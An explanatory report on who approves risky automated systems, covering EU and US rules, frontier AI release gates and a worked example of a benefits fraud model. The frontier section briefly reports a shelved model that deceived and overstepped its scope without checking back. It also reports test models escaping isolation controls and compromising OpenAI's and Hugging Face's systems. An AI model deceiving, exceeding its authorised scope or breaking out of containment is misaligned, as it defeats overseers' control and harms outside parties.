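Under contractualism, the official at an approval gate would need reasons that they could give to a particular claimant, and a fall in the total would not be one. Appeals would also matter, because nobody knows until afterwards who will have the strongest complaint. If an appeal restored payments within three days instead of six weeks, the agency would have much less to justify.

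### Authorisation by the public

Although members of the public can't consent one at a time, they might consent collectively through a legislature, which can authorise a fraud programme, set limits on it and hold a minister responsible for the results. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, treats who should evaluate societal risks as an ethical question, because people have less choice about these risks than about what they eat.

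*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong can be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million. Officials sometimes resist public involvement because they think people misunderstand the numbers, but someone more worried than the engineers may be allowing for the engineers' mistakes.

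Voting protects some people better than others. Claimants born abroad face the highest risk from the model, and those who aren't citizens usually can't vote in national elections. A majority may be content with a system that makes most people safer at a minority's expense. A parliament that voted for "fraud checks" never considered whether one group should be 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to lose a payment.

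Democratic authorisation would therefore require more than a general law. The agency would have to publish its main figures before launch and consult the people most at risk, whether or not they can vote. Somebody answerable to voters would also need the power to stop the system. Canada comes fairly close to meeting this last requirement by using a committee of ministers for its highest impact level.

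The agency can consult people and still go ahead despite their objections, so consulting them doesn't mean they have consented. Consultation can still change the decision by giving the agency new facts. A tenants' group might tell the agency that people in temporary housing get their post weeks late, which a test on past files wouldn't reveal.

### Rules that bring in an outsider

Under Article 36 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing personal data if its impact assessment shows a high risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. It sends the authority the assessment, the purposes of the processing and the planned safeguards.

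If the authority thinks the processing would break the regulation, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can add six more for a complex case. It can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers, including banning the processing. If it doesn't respond, the organisation hasn't received approval, and the authority can still intervene later.

The weakness is that the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high. The benefits agency could say that its caseworkers have cut wrongly stopped payments from 3,500 to 700, conclude that the risk is no longer high, and never contact the authority. An agency that looks harder for problems is more likely to have to consult the authority. Article 36 lets EU countries close this gap for public-interest tasks, including social protection, by requiring organisations to get the authority's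 permission in advance.

The AI Act requires outside conformity assessment for some high-risk systems. An independent "notified body" checks the system against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The body examines the technical documents and the provider's quality management, and can refuse a certificate. But most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses don't need this. Providers of AI for benefits, hiring or education check their own systems.

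The main exception on that list is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A provider of biometric AI can check its own system if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Delays in writing the standards could therefore increase outside review. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for that product, which often already involves an outside body.

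Providers usually choose and pay their notified body, which gives the body a reason to please them. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead.

These procedures only partly address the consent argument. A data protection authority can tell the benefits agency that its processing is unlawful, and a notified body can find that a product does not comply with the Act. Neither represents the claimants or decides on their behalf that 700 mistakes are acceptable for the sake of catching fraud.

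### Who decides to release a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can endanger people who have no connection with the company that makes them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers severe risks, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The victims might never have used an OpenAI product. An appeal would not help them, because nobody made a decision about them individually, and compensation can't help those who died. It therefore matters much more who decides whether to release the model and whom that person answers to.

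Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the chief executive or somebody the chief executive designates accepts the residual risk and makes the final decision to deploy. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The group can't block a release by delaying its advice, because leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

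The most senior person therefore signs, but that person also chooses the reviewers. OpenAI's governance framework says the company "may" seek outside experts' views. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes.

Some of this may change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, the staff behind the evidence, in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained.

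Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the decision on whether to go ahead. Before acting on it, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, but they didn't need the trust's agreement. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave the responsibility to a corporate governance body rather than a single named person. When a model reached a dangerous level of capability, that body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. A committee can bring in more expertise, but it is harder to hold to account than a named official.

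#### The model that OpenAI shelved

An internal gate can stop a major product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within the authorised scope and the other about reporting its actions.

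This refusal came with a launch date approaching and a stock market listing expected, which is good evidence that OpenAI's approval gate isn't a formality. But outsiders couldn't have predicted it from the Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework treats deception as evidence about whether safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't say how much deception is too much. The public benefited from the company's caution, but had no published limit to hold the company to in future.

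Approval before release can also come too late to protect people outside the organisation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. Hugging Face thus bore a risk from models that OpenAI had not yet decided to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at its highest capability level, "Critical".

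#### Different companies, the same public

Each company judges the risk of its own models, but the public bears the risk from all of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own models. But if four companies each had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 34%.

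One company's release can also affect another's standards. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but the people at risk have no say in judging whether OpenAI has met them.

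### The government steps in

In June 2026 the US government overrode a company's release decision. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

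The episode shows that an elected government can stop a model within days, which no advisory group at a company can do, but it is a poor example of democratic authorisation. Export controls are meant to restrict which technology reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, and the public gets no hearing on the risks it should bear at home. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the new process remained confidential, so voters can't easily hold the government to account for the standard it applies.

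### The case for and against outside approval

The best argument for outside approval is that companies and agencies have no special authority to decide what risks other people should accept. Even if OpenAI's staff know better than anyone how often a model deceives its users, that doesn't make them the right people to decide whether the public should accept a one in a thousand chance of a disaster.

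An outsider also has less to lose by refusing than a chief executive with investors or the head of a fraud unit with targets.

The usual objection to government review is that reviewers may be several months behind the company's own researchers and may miss a problem that an insider would notice. OpenAI is trying a partial remedy. Its November 2026 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules on publication. This should give outsiders much better evidence, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership still makes the release decision.

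OpenAI also wants governments to strengthen public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Meanwhile, it plans to develop voluntary standards with other companies, "with or without government support". Voluntary standards can be ready sooner than a law, but a company that dislikes them can stop following them.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. An official who can block a release can also use that power to punish a company or help its rival, and secrecy makes such abuse hard to detect. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. But a government can keep those details confidential and still publish its criteria, its deadlines and a summary of its reasons, and let a court examine the rest in private.

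Delay can also harm people. In the benefits case, a 14-week consultation would mean about 80 more people losing money under the old system. If the consultation led the agency to add the second reader, that change would save another 140 payments a year and make up for the delay in about seven months. If the consultation changed nothing, no saved payments would offset those 80 people's losses.

Outside approval therefore makes sense only for systems where a mistake would be very large or irreversible, or where the people at risk can't refuse, complain or vote. The most dangerous frontier models clearly qualify. The benefits model may qualify too if its burden falls mainly on non-citizens, while a tool that sorts the agency's post doesn't. The outside body could set the limit, keep a veto, and leave decisions within that limit to the official who knows the system.

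## What the approval record says and when approval ends

The agency needs an approval record that explains why it thought the benefits model's mistakes were tolerable and gives a new director enough detail to work out whether the approval still covers the system. Two years after the model goes live, a claimant's lawyer may want that explanation, the director who signed the approval may have moved to another agency, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

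### The seven parts of a federal impact assessment

For high-impact AI in US agencies, most of the record is in the impact assessment. OMB requires it to cover seven subjects:

| Part | What the agency must write down |
|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | What the AI is for and what it should improve compared with the existing process, supported by metrics or a qualitative analysis |
| Data | Where the data came from, how the agency or vendor prepared them, why they suit the purpose, and what they contain about legally protected groups |
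| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with planned safeguards |
| Reassessment | Dates for periodic reassessment, and what the agency will retest after a significant modification |
| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings |
| Independent review | The reviewer's findings and comments |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk |

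The cost analysis covers only the agency's own money. If the benefits agency expects to save $3 million, that figure goes under costs, while rent payments that honest claimants miss go under potential impacts, perhaps several pages earlier and probably not in dollars. An official who skips to the cost analysis will therefore think the decision is easier than it is.

Risk acceptance has the least detailed requirements. OMB requires a signature, but not a statement of how much risk the official is accepting, why it is acceptable, what conditions apply or when the acceptance ends. An official could comply by signing a page of reasons or just the words "risk accepted". The agency must schedule reassessments, but M-25-21 doesn't make the approval lapse if nobody carries them out.

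### Getting the reviewer's comments to the signer

The accepting official must have the reviewer's comments when making the decision. A criticism that arrives a week after launch is harder to act on because staff have already learned the new system.

Most of the other parts probably come from people who built the system or want to use it. Suppose they report that caseworkers cleared 80% of the honest claims in a test, and the reviewer points out that the test used only 100 honest claims and the caseworkers knew they were being tested. If the head of the fraud unit summarises this as "minor comments on sample size", the director will treat a rough estimate as a firm one. Once the director has the original comments, nobody can later claim that the director didn't know about these problems.

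OMB doesn't require the director to reply to objections, but a sensible record would include a short answer to each one, giving the director's reason for rejecting it or the condition that deals with it. That might take ten minutes, and an auditor could easily spot an unanswered objection.

### The security authorisation package

The same system's security authorisation produces a different set of documents. NIST lists an executive summary, a security and privacy plan, assessment reports, and a "plan of action and milestones". The security and privacy plan describes the protections the system should have, and the assessment reports describe how well they work. The plan of action lists the weaknesses the agency still intends to fix. An entry might record that former caseworkers can log in for a month after they leave, and that the IT team will correct this by 30 April.

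The authorising official then either authorises the system or refuses. Officials can attach conditions, but NIST doesn't treat "authorised with conditions" as a separate kind of decision. An authorisation comes with terms, a termination date or review schedule, and any events that would trigger a review. The system's owner must acknowledge and follow the terms, and the official must keep verifying that the owner does so.

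The official also cannot give "interim" authorisation to a system that isn't ready (NIST, 2021). The official can authorise a short live test before all the protections are in place, but that authorisation ends when the test does.

The AI assessment compares the system with the existing process and covers people's rights in more depth than the security package does. The security package better covers what happens after approval, because it has a repair list, enforceable terms and an end date. M-25-21 doesn't prevent an agency from adding all three to its AI record.

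### The European file

In the EU, the main file is the provider's technical documentation. The 2024 text of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires the provider to draw it up before selling a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. It must contain enough information for authorities to judge whether the system complies. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, its contents include the system's limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight arrangements, and changes made during the system's life.

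Providers must keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years, along with their quality management documents, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*). Each EU country must decide how its authorities will get access if a provider goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are up.

The ten years start when the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service, not when the last customer stops using it. If a benefits office starts using a system in January 2028 and still uses it in February 2038, the provider's duty under Article 18 may already have ended. The file doesn't include the office's reasons for thinking the system's mistakes were tolerable for its own claimants.

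M-25-21 sets no retention period for impact assessments, and NIST leaves the period for security decisions to each organisation's records policy. A benefits agency should keep its approval record at least until the last affected claimant can no longer appeal or sue.

### Conditions that somebody can check

Suppose the benefits agency adds a second reader for every file and tries the system for three months in one office. Based on the trial, it expects to wrongly stop about 360 payments a year, or 30 a month. The director wants to approve national use with conditions, which fall into six types:

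| Type of condition | Too vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Use the model responsibly | Rank new claims for fraud checks, and give the scores to no other office |
| Limit on scale | Avoid excessive flagging | Flag at most 5,000 claims a year |
| Required safeguard | Keep a human in the loop | The payment system blocks a stop until two caseworkers have each recorded a reason |
| Monitoring threshold | Watch for errors | Suspend the model if investigators find 45 or more wrongly stopped payments in a month |
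| Repair deadline | Improve fairness | Test the model without the fields that cause the gap between groups by 30 September |
| Expiry | Review regularly | Approval ends on 31 January 2028 unless the director signs again |

A condition is checkable if two people who had no part in the project could look at the same records and agree on whether the agency had met it. Such a condition usually needs a number or a definite event, a date, someone responsible for checking, and a stated consequence if the agency doesn't meet it. "Caseworkers must read each file carefully" is not checkable because no record shows how carefully anyone read. Most of NIST's examples of operating restrictions, such as fewer users, shorter hours, extra logging and fewer functions, are easy to check.

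Having software enforce the condition is better still. A caseworker in a hurry can ignore a written rule about second readers but can't get past a payment system that requires entries from two caseworkers. The software can't verify that the second caseworker read anything, though, so the agency still has to plant known mistakes occasionally and count how many the staff catch.

#### Choosing a threshold

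A monitoring threshold needs to allow for chance variation in the number of mistakes. If the average is 30 a month, a threshold of 35 would have a 93% chance of suspending a system at least once a year even though it was working exactly as approved, and staff would soon learn to ignore the threshold. A threshold of 45 would have only about a 7% chance of a false alarm over a year. If second readers stopped catching anything and mistakes rose to 58 a month, that threshold would still have about a 97% chance of catching the problem within a month.

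But the warning would come late, because the agency learns that a payment was wrongly stopped only when an investigator finishes the case, up to six weeks afterwards. The share of flags that the first caseworkers clear is available every day. It should be about 56%, since they clear 2,800 of the 5,000 flagged claims. If it drops below 50% for a month, the caseworkers may have started approving flags without reading them, or the model may have got better at finding fraud. The agency should therefore investigate a drop rather than automatically suspend the model.

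#### Why an expiry date helps

When an approval has an expiry date, somebody has to take the initiative to continue using the system, rather than to stop it after staff have come to depend on it.

An expiry date can also do harm if the agency forgets to renew the approval. About 53 more honest claimants would lose their payments each month the agency was back on the old system. The record should require a reminder a few months before the approval expires, and reviewers need time set aside for the renewal.

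### A sample record

The record below is illustrative. The agency, the people and all the figures are invented.

| Illustrative record | Benefits fraud-ranking model, version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Use | Ranks 100,000 new claims a year and flags 5,000. Two caseworkers read a file before a payment stops. |
| Benefit | Finds about 1,500 frauds a year, 600 more than tips did. |
| Cost | $460,000 a year, against expected savings of $3 million. |
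| Evidence | Three-month trial in one office: 125 flags, 88 of them on honest claims. First readers cleared 70 of the 88 and second readers 9 more, so 9 honest claimants lost payments. Both readers passed on all 37 frauds. |
| Residual risk | About 360 honest claimants a year lose payments for up to six weeks (plausible range 190 to 640). The old system's figure was 1,000. |
| Risk to people born abroad | About 160 of the 360, though they are a fifth of honest claimants (plausible range 60 to 360). The old system's figure was 200. |
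| Not known | Whether caseworkers will stay careful, and whether honest people will stop applying. |
| Reviewer's dissent | Advises against national use. The trial included only 35 honest flagged claimants born abroad, and 4 lost payments. It can't rule out that this group will do worse than under the old system. |
| Director's answer | The total falls even at the top of the range, and waiting would prolong the old system's mistakes. Condition 4 limits the risk to the group. |
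| Condition 1 | No other use of the scores, and no more than 5,000 flags a year. |
| Condition 2 | More than 30 stopped payments in a day need a manager's approval. |
| Condition 3 | The fraud unit suspends the model within one working day if investigators find 45 or more wrongly stopped payments in a month. Only the director can restart it. |
| Condition 4 | By 30 June 2027, the statistics division reports wrongly stopped payments from February to April for people born abroad. If there are more than 50, the agency keeps paying all flagged claimants until investigators finish. |
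| Condition 5 | By 30 September 2027, the agency tests the model without the fields that cause the gap between groups. If it misses the date, approval ends. |
| If approval ends | No new stops. The agency resumes payments it stopped because of a flag until investigators finish. |
| Legal advice | Dated 12 January 2027 and attached. |
| Reviewer | L. Brandt, Audit Methods Division |
| Accepting official | M. Okafor, Director of Benefit Payments, signed 20 January 2027 |
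| Valid | 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028 |

The reviewer and the director accept the same numbers but disagree about what to do. The director relies on the total number of mistakes, which is almost certainly lower than under the old system. The reviewer points to the results for people born abroad, because 4 mistakes among 35 people could mean either a large improvement or a large deterioration for that group. Another director could reasonably refuse approval on the same evidence and extend the trial until it included more people born abroad.

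Condition 4 is a compromise, and claimants bear the consequences if the reviewer is right. The old system wrongly stopped about 50 payments to this group every three months, so the condition takes effect only after at least one such period of worse results.

### What ends an approval

The official can withdraw an approval before it expires. NIST's security rules allow this when somebody breaks the terms, the system violates policy or monitoring finds an unacceptable rise in risk. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly.

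Switching off the benefits model doesn't restore the payments the agency has already stopped because of its flags. If each stop lasts six weeks, about 40 honest claimants and 170 fraudulent ones are without payments on any given day. Unless the approval record covers these cases, the agency could withdraw approval and still leave about 40 honest claimants waiting for their flags to be resolved.

When the official responsible for a security authorisation changes, the new official must also review the file and, if the risk is acceptable, sign a new decision. Otherwise the official can reopen the authorisation or set new terms, without extending the original end date. M-25-21 has no such rule, so an AI system can stay in use after the only person who accepted its risk has left the role. An agency could easily adopt the security rule for AI.

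#### When the system is no longer the one approved

M-25-21 defines a significant modification as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. An agency can apply this test by checking whether each statement in the approval record is still true.

Suppose the head of the fraud unit moves a slider, without changing any code, so that the model flags 10,000 claims instead of 5,000. Only 500 of the claims it didn't flag before are fraudulent, so at least 4,500 of the 5,000 new flags must fall on honest people. The number of honest claimants flagged rises from 3,500 to at least 8,000. If caseworkers stay as careful as they were in the trial, despite having twice as many files, the agency wrongly stops at least 800 payments a year instead of 360. The residual risk figures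 in the old record are now badly wrong, so the change is a significant modification.

M-25-21 doesn't specify who decides whether a modification is significant, whether the system must stop during reassessment, or whether somebody must sign again. The agency has to settle these questions in its own procedures. Requiring a new signature before the change goes live would be safest, because the earlier signer accepted a different risk.

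The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea, "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under the 2024 text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if its current user keeps using it. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

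The American test depends on whether the old documents would mislead people, while the European test also depends on what the provider anticipated. A provider that describes its plans broadly at the start can therefore make more changes later without a new assessment. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because it affects who pays for reassessment.

CERRE applies the European definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, adds their attendance records and has it analyse video recordings, the changes are probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all advertised jobs, retrains it on the past year's applications, or adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. Adjusting the weights and cut-off closely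 resembles moving the benefits agency's slider.

#### A supplier's silent update

The retailer's supplier might also replace the underlying language model with a newer version that significantly changes the accuracy of the rankings. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what changes were foreseen in the original assessment. The retailer may not know the model has been replaced because, as CERRE points out, the Act has few rules on how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about changes.

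M-25-21 requires monitoring designed to detect changes to a system after deployment. The benefits agency could keep 1,000 old claims and have the system rank them every week. If the model hasn't changed, the ranking should be the same each time. But a language model may give slightly different answers to the same question, so the agency would need to measure the normal variation first. This check can reveal an unannounced change within days, but not whether the change is harmful. To determine that, the agency needs claims with known outcomes, including enough from each group.

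Small updates can also add up. If each of 12 monthly updates increased the number of wrongly stopped payments by 5%, no single update would look alarming, but the total would rise from 360 to almost 650 a year. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the one the director approved, not just with last month's. CERRE suggests that the EU could periodically reassess whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification.

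An update to one AI system can also cause harm in another that has not changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The same estimate now means something slightly different, so the ward system's alarms may become less reliable. Each supplier could truthfully report that it had made no substantial modification. The hospital's record for the ward system should therefore name the systems that supply its inputs, so that a change to any of them triggers a check.

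#### Reuse for a new purpose

An old approval is least useful when someone uses the system for a new purpose, because the approval was based on evidence about different people and decisions. Under the AI Act, a company that builds an applicant-ranking tool on top of a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never alters the chatbot.

It is harder to classify a company that gives the chatbot to all its staff, some of whom use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE points out that a general-purpose system has no original conformity assessment to compare the new use with. An AI agent with access to the company's files might start sorting candidates as part of a broader task, without anyone deciding that it should. An approval for a general-purpose tool should therefore list the uses it covers, and the company should block the agent's access to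 personnel files if hiring isn't on the list.

### Approving changes in advance

If every update needs a new review, staff may put off updates that would help people. The benefits model will get worse as fraudsters change their habits, but the fraud unit might keep using the old version for two years to avoid the paperwork.

Since the end of 2022, US medical device law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. The usual rules apply to changes outside the plan.

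The EU's Article 43, in its 2024 text, has a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

M-25-21 has no formal equivalent, but the benefits agency could write a plan into the reassessment part of its assessment:

1. The agency may retrain the model every six months on newly investigated claims, using the same fields.
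2. Before release, it tests the new version on recent claims with known outcomes, including at least 640 honest claims from people born abroad.
3. The new version goes live only if it catches at least as much fraud as the approved version and wrongly flags no larger a share of honest people, either overall or in that group.
4. The agency keeps the old version ready for three months in case it needs to switch back.

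Adding bank transactions or flagging more claims would fall outside this plan. A plan that allowed "improvements to performance" would cover almost any change, so the director would in effect have approved systems that didn't exist yet.

Even a narrow plan protects people only from the problems its tests can find. In the hospital example, CERRE assumes that such a plan covered the update to the first system, but the harm still appeared in another supplier's product.

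A CERRE paper warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that companies stop improving their systems. CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the paper's series, and such companies would benefit from a narrower reading. CERRE states that the research is independent. The warning is still fair, but an advance plan is a better answer than a looser definition, because someone has to agree to the limits before the change happens.

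Security officials can instead use ongoing authorisation, which replaces the fixed end date with continuous monitoring and regular reviews. It requires a full initial review and a robust monitoring programme, and NIST considers it impractical unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring. Software can detect an open network port in seconds, for example. Ongoing authorisation is a poor fit for the benefits model because only an investigator can establish that a claimant was honest.

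### What the public gets to see

Most of this record stays inside the agency. For each high-impact use in operation, OMB has agencies report in an inventory whether they have done the testing, the impact assessment and the independent review. They must also describe the potential impacts and answer questions about monitoring, training, fail-safes, appeals and public feedback. The inventory has no field for the reviewer's comments, the size of the residual risk, the approval's conditions and expiry date, or the name of the person who signed it. A claimant's lawyer could learn that somebody had reviewed the benefits model, but not that the reviewer had advised against using it nationally.

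When describing an AI use, an agency may leave out details the law lets it withhold, but it must still publish the rest. OMB bars agencies from withholding information to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to prevent embarrassment.

The fuller documents usually stay in internal systems. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reported that the Department of Labor keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository" and that the Department of Transportation tracks high-impact determinations, waivers and risk mitigation plans in its own database.

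In Canada, departments must publish the final results of the impact questionnaire in both official languages after privacy officials have reviewed them (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat). They must also update the published results on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. The EU requires providers to register high-risk systems in a central database, but the technical documentation is for the authorities.

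#### Security

Security is a good reason to withhold parts of the record. If the benefits agency published the fields its model uses, fraudsters could adjust their claims to avoid being flagged. A list of unrepaired weaknesses would help hackers, and NIST requires agencies to mark and protect such information.

But little of the sample record would help either group. A fraudster gains nothing from learning that the agency expects 360 mistakes a year or that approval ends in January. Publishing the daily limit of 30 stopped payments is riskier, because a fraud ring could file hundreds of suspicious claims at once to overwhelm the manager who approves any stops beyond it. The agency could publish that a limit exists and withhold the number.

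#### Candour

Whether to publish the reviewer's comments is harder to decide. A reviewer who expects them to appear in a newspaper may write more cautiously, or raise the worst problem by phone and leave it out of the file. The director would then have less useful advice. Because of this concern, US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold some of the advice that officials give each other before a decision.

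But secrecy also makes a reviewer easier to ignore. The director in the sample record had to answer the objection about people born abroad, and would probably do so more carefully if a tenants' group or a journalist were going to read the answer. Outsiders may also know something that changes the decision, such as whether people born abroad are less likely to appeal.

A reasonable compromise is to publish each unresolved objection and the official's answer once the decision is made, without naming the reviewer, and to keep drafts and earlier discussions private. If the agency publishes only a summary, as Canada allows for peer reviews, the reviewer should write or at least approve it, because a summary can leave out the most awkward criticism.

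The agency should also put the public version where the people affected will find it. An honest claimant whose payment has just stopped is unlikely to search a government data portal, but the letter announcing the stop could include a link to the record and the number to call.

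## Waivers, pilots and how far the rules were followed

Waiving a test differs from accepting a known risk because the system goes ahead without anyone finding out how large the harm is. A director who approves the benefits model after a three-month trial knows that about 360 honest claimants a year will lose payments for up to six weeks, and has decided that this is tolerable. If the Chief AI Officer had excused the fraud unit from testing the model, the director could still approve it, but would not know the true figure, which might be 100 or 3,000.

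If the agency waives its appeals process, the director can still estimate the damage, because the same 360 people will lose payments and some will wait longer to get the money back. But if it waives testing or independent review, the director has no basis for an estimate. An agency should therefore be most reluctant to waive the work that measures a risk, yet M-25-21 sets one waiver procedure for all of its requirements.

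### Grounds for a waiver

OMB lets a Chief AI Officer waive one or more requirements for a particular high-impact system if meeting them would do either of these things:

- increase the risks to safety or rights overall
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

The first ground fits emergencies. After a flood, for example, the benefits agency might want AI to sort 20,000 urgent claims, and waiting six weeks for testing could leave more people without food than the untested system's mistakes would.

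The second ground is much looser because it concerns the agency's work and doesn't require any benefit to the people at risk. The head of the fraud unit could point out that about 12 more frauds get through every week without the model. The Chief AI Officer decides whether that is an "unacceptable" impediment to a "critical" operation, since OMB defines neither word.

The officer must put the decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of the specific system and its context. This is harder when the waived requirement is testing, because the officer must then judge the risk from weaker evidence, such as the vendor's figures or another agency's experience. OMB says the impact assessment should refer to any waivers, so the person who signs should at least learn which checks were waived.

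Several other rules are meant to stop waivers from piling up. The officer, who must decide each waiver personally and recertify it every year, must also keep a central list of waivers and reassess any waiver if the conditions of use change significantly. The officer must send OMB each waiver's scope, justification and evidence within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows, or state that it has no waivers.

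M-25-21 doesn't require OMB to agree to a waiver, though, and doesn't limit how often an officer can renew one. The yearly certification should catch a flood waiver that is still in force long after the flood. But the person certifying the waiver will often be the one who granted it, who also has the job of promoting AI.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected to the "unacceptable impediment" ground in the draft of the 2024 memorandum. It thought agencies would meet the standard too easily, and that the public would never learn of the waivers because the draft didn't require agencies to report them publicly. The 2025 memorandum addresses the second objection but not the first. Langevin argues that the 2025 standard is more permissive than the 2024 one. The Brennan Center's objection suggests that the wording predates the 2025 memorandum, so any difference is probably in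 how willing officers are to use that ground.

Agencies' own plans, mostly published in autumn 2025, contain little information about waivers. Langevin found that the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington expected to grant no waivers, while Homeland Security and the General Services Administration didn't disclose whether they had any.

### The pilot exemption

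A pilot can skip the required practices without a waiver. Langevin identifies this exemption as new in the 2025 memorandum. OMB sets four conditions:

1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
2. The Chief AI Officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
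4. The agency still applies the required practices where practicable.

Some exemption of this kind makes sense, because certain risks show up only in live use.

But a trial can harm people too. In the benefits agency's three-month trial, 9 honest claimants lost payments, and under the exemption they might have had no appeal. The agency could also have run the trial without an independent review or a signed risk acceptance if it decided these weren't practicable. The Chief AI Officer's certification doesn't replace these safeguards, because OMB doesn't say what the officer must check before giving it.

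The memorandum doesn't define "limited" either. If claims were split evenly among ten offices, the fraud unit could run a three-month pilot in each office in turn and cover the whole country in two and a half years without completing an impact assessment. An agency can prevent this by setting the pilot's end date and maximum number of flags at the start, and by treating a second pilot of the same system as ordinary use.

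The exemption could cover a lot of federal AI. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the 2025 uses with a known stage were in a pilot or hadn't yet been deployed.

### Homeland Security's directive

The Department of Homeland Security has given its Chief AI Officer a broader waiver power than OMB's. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that a revised directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions.

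One of those prohibitions covers improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", along with predictions of people's emotional state or future behaviour. This matters in practice because Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, awarded a $125 million contract in the same month for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before they happen.

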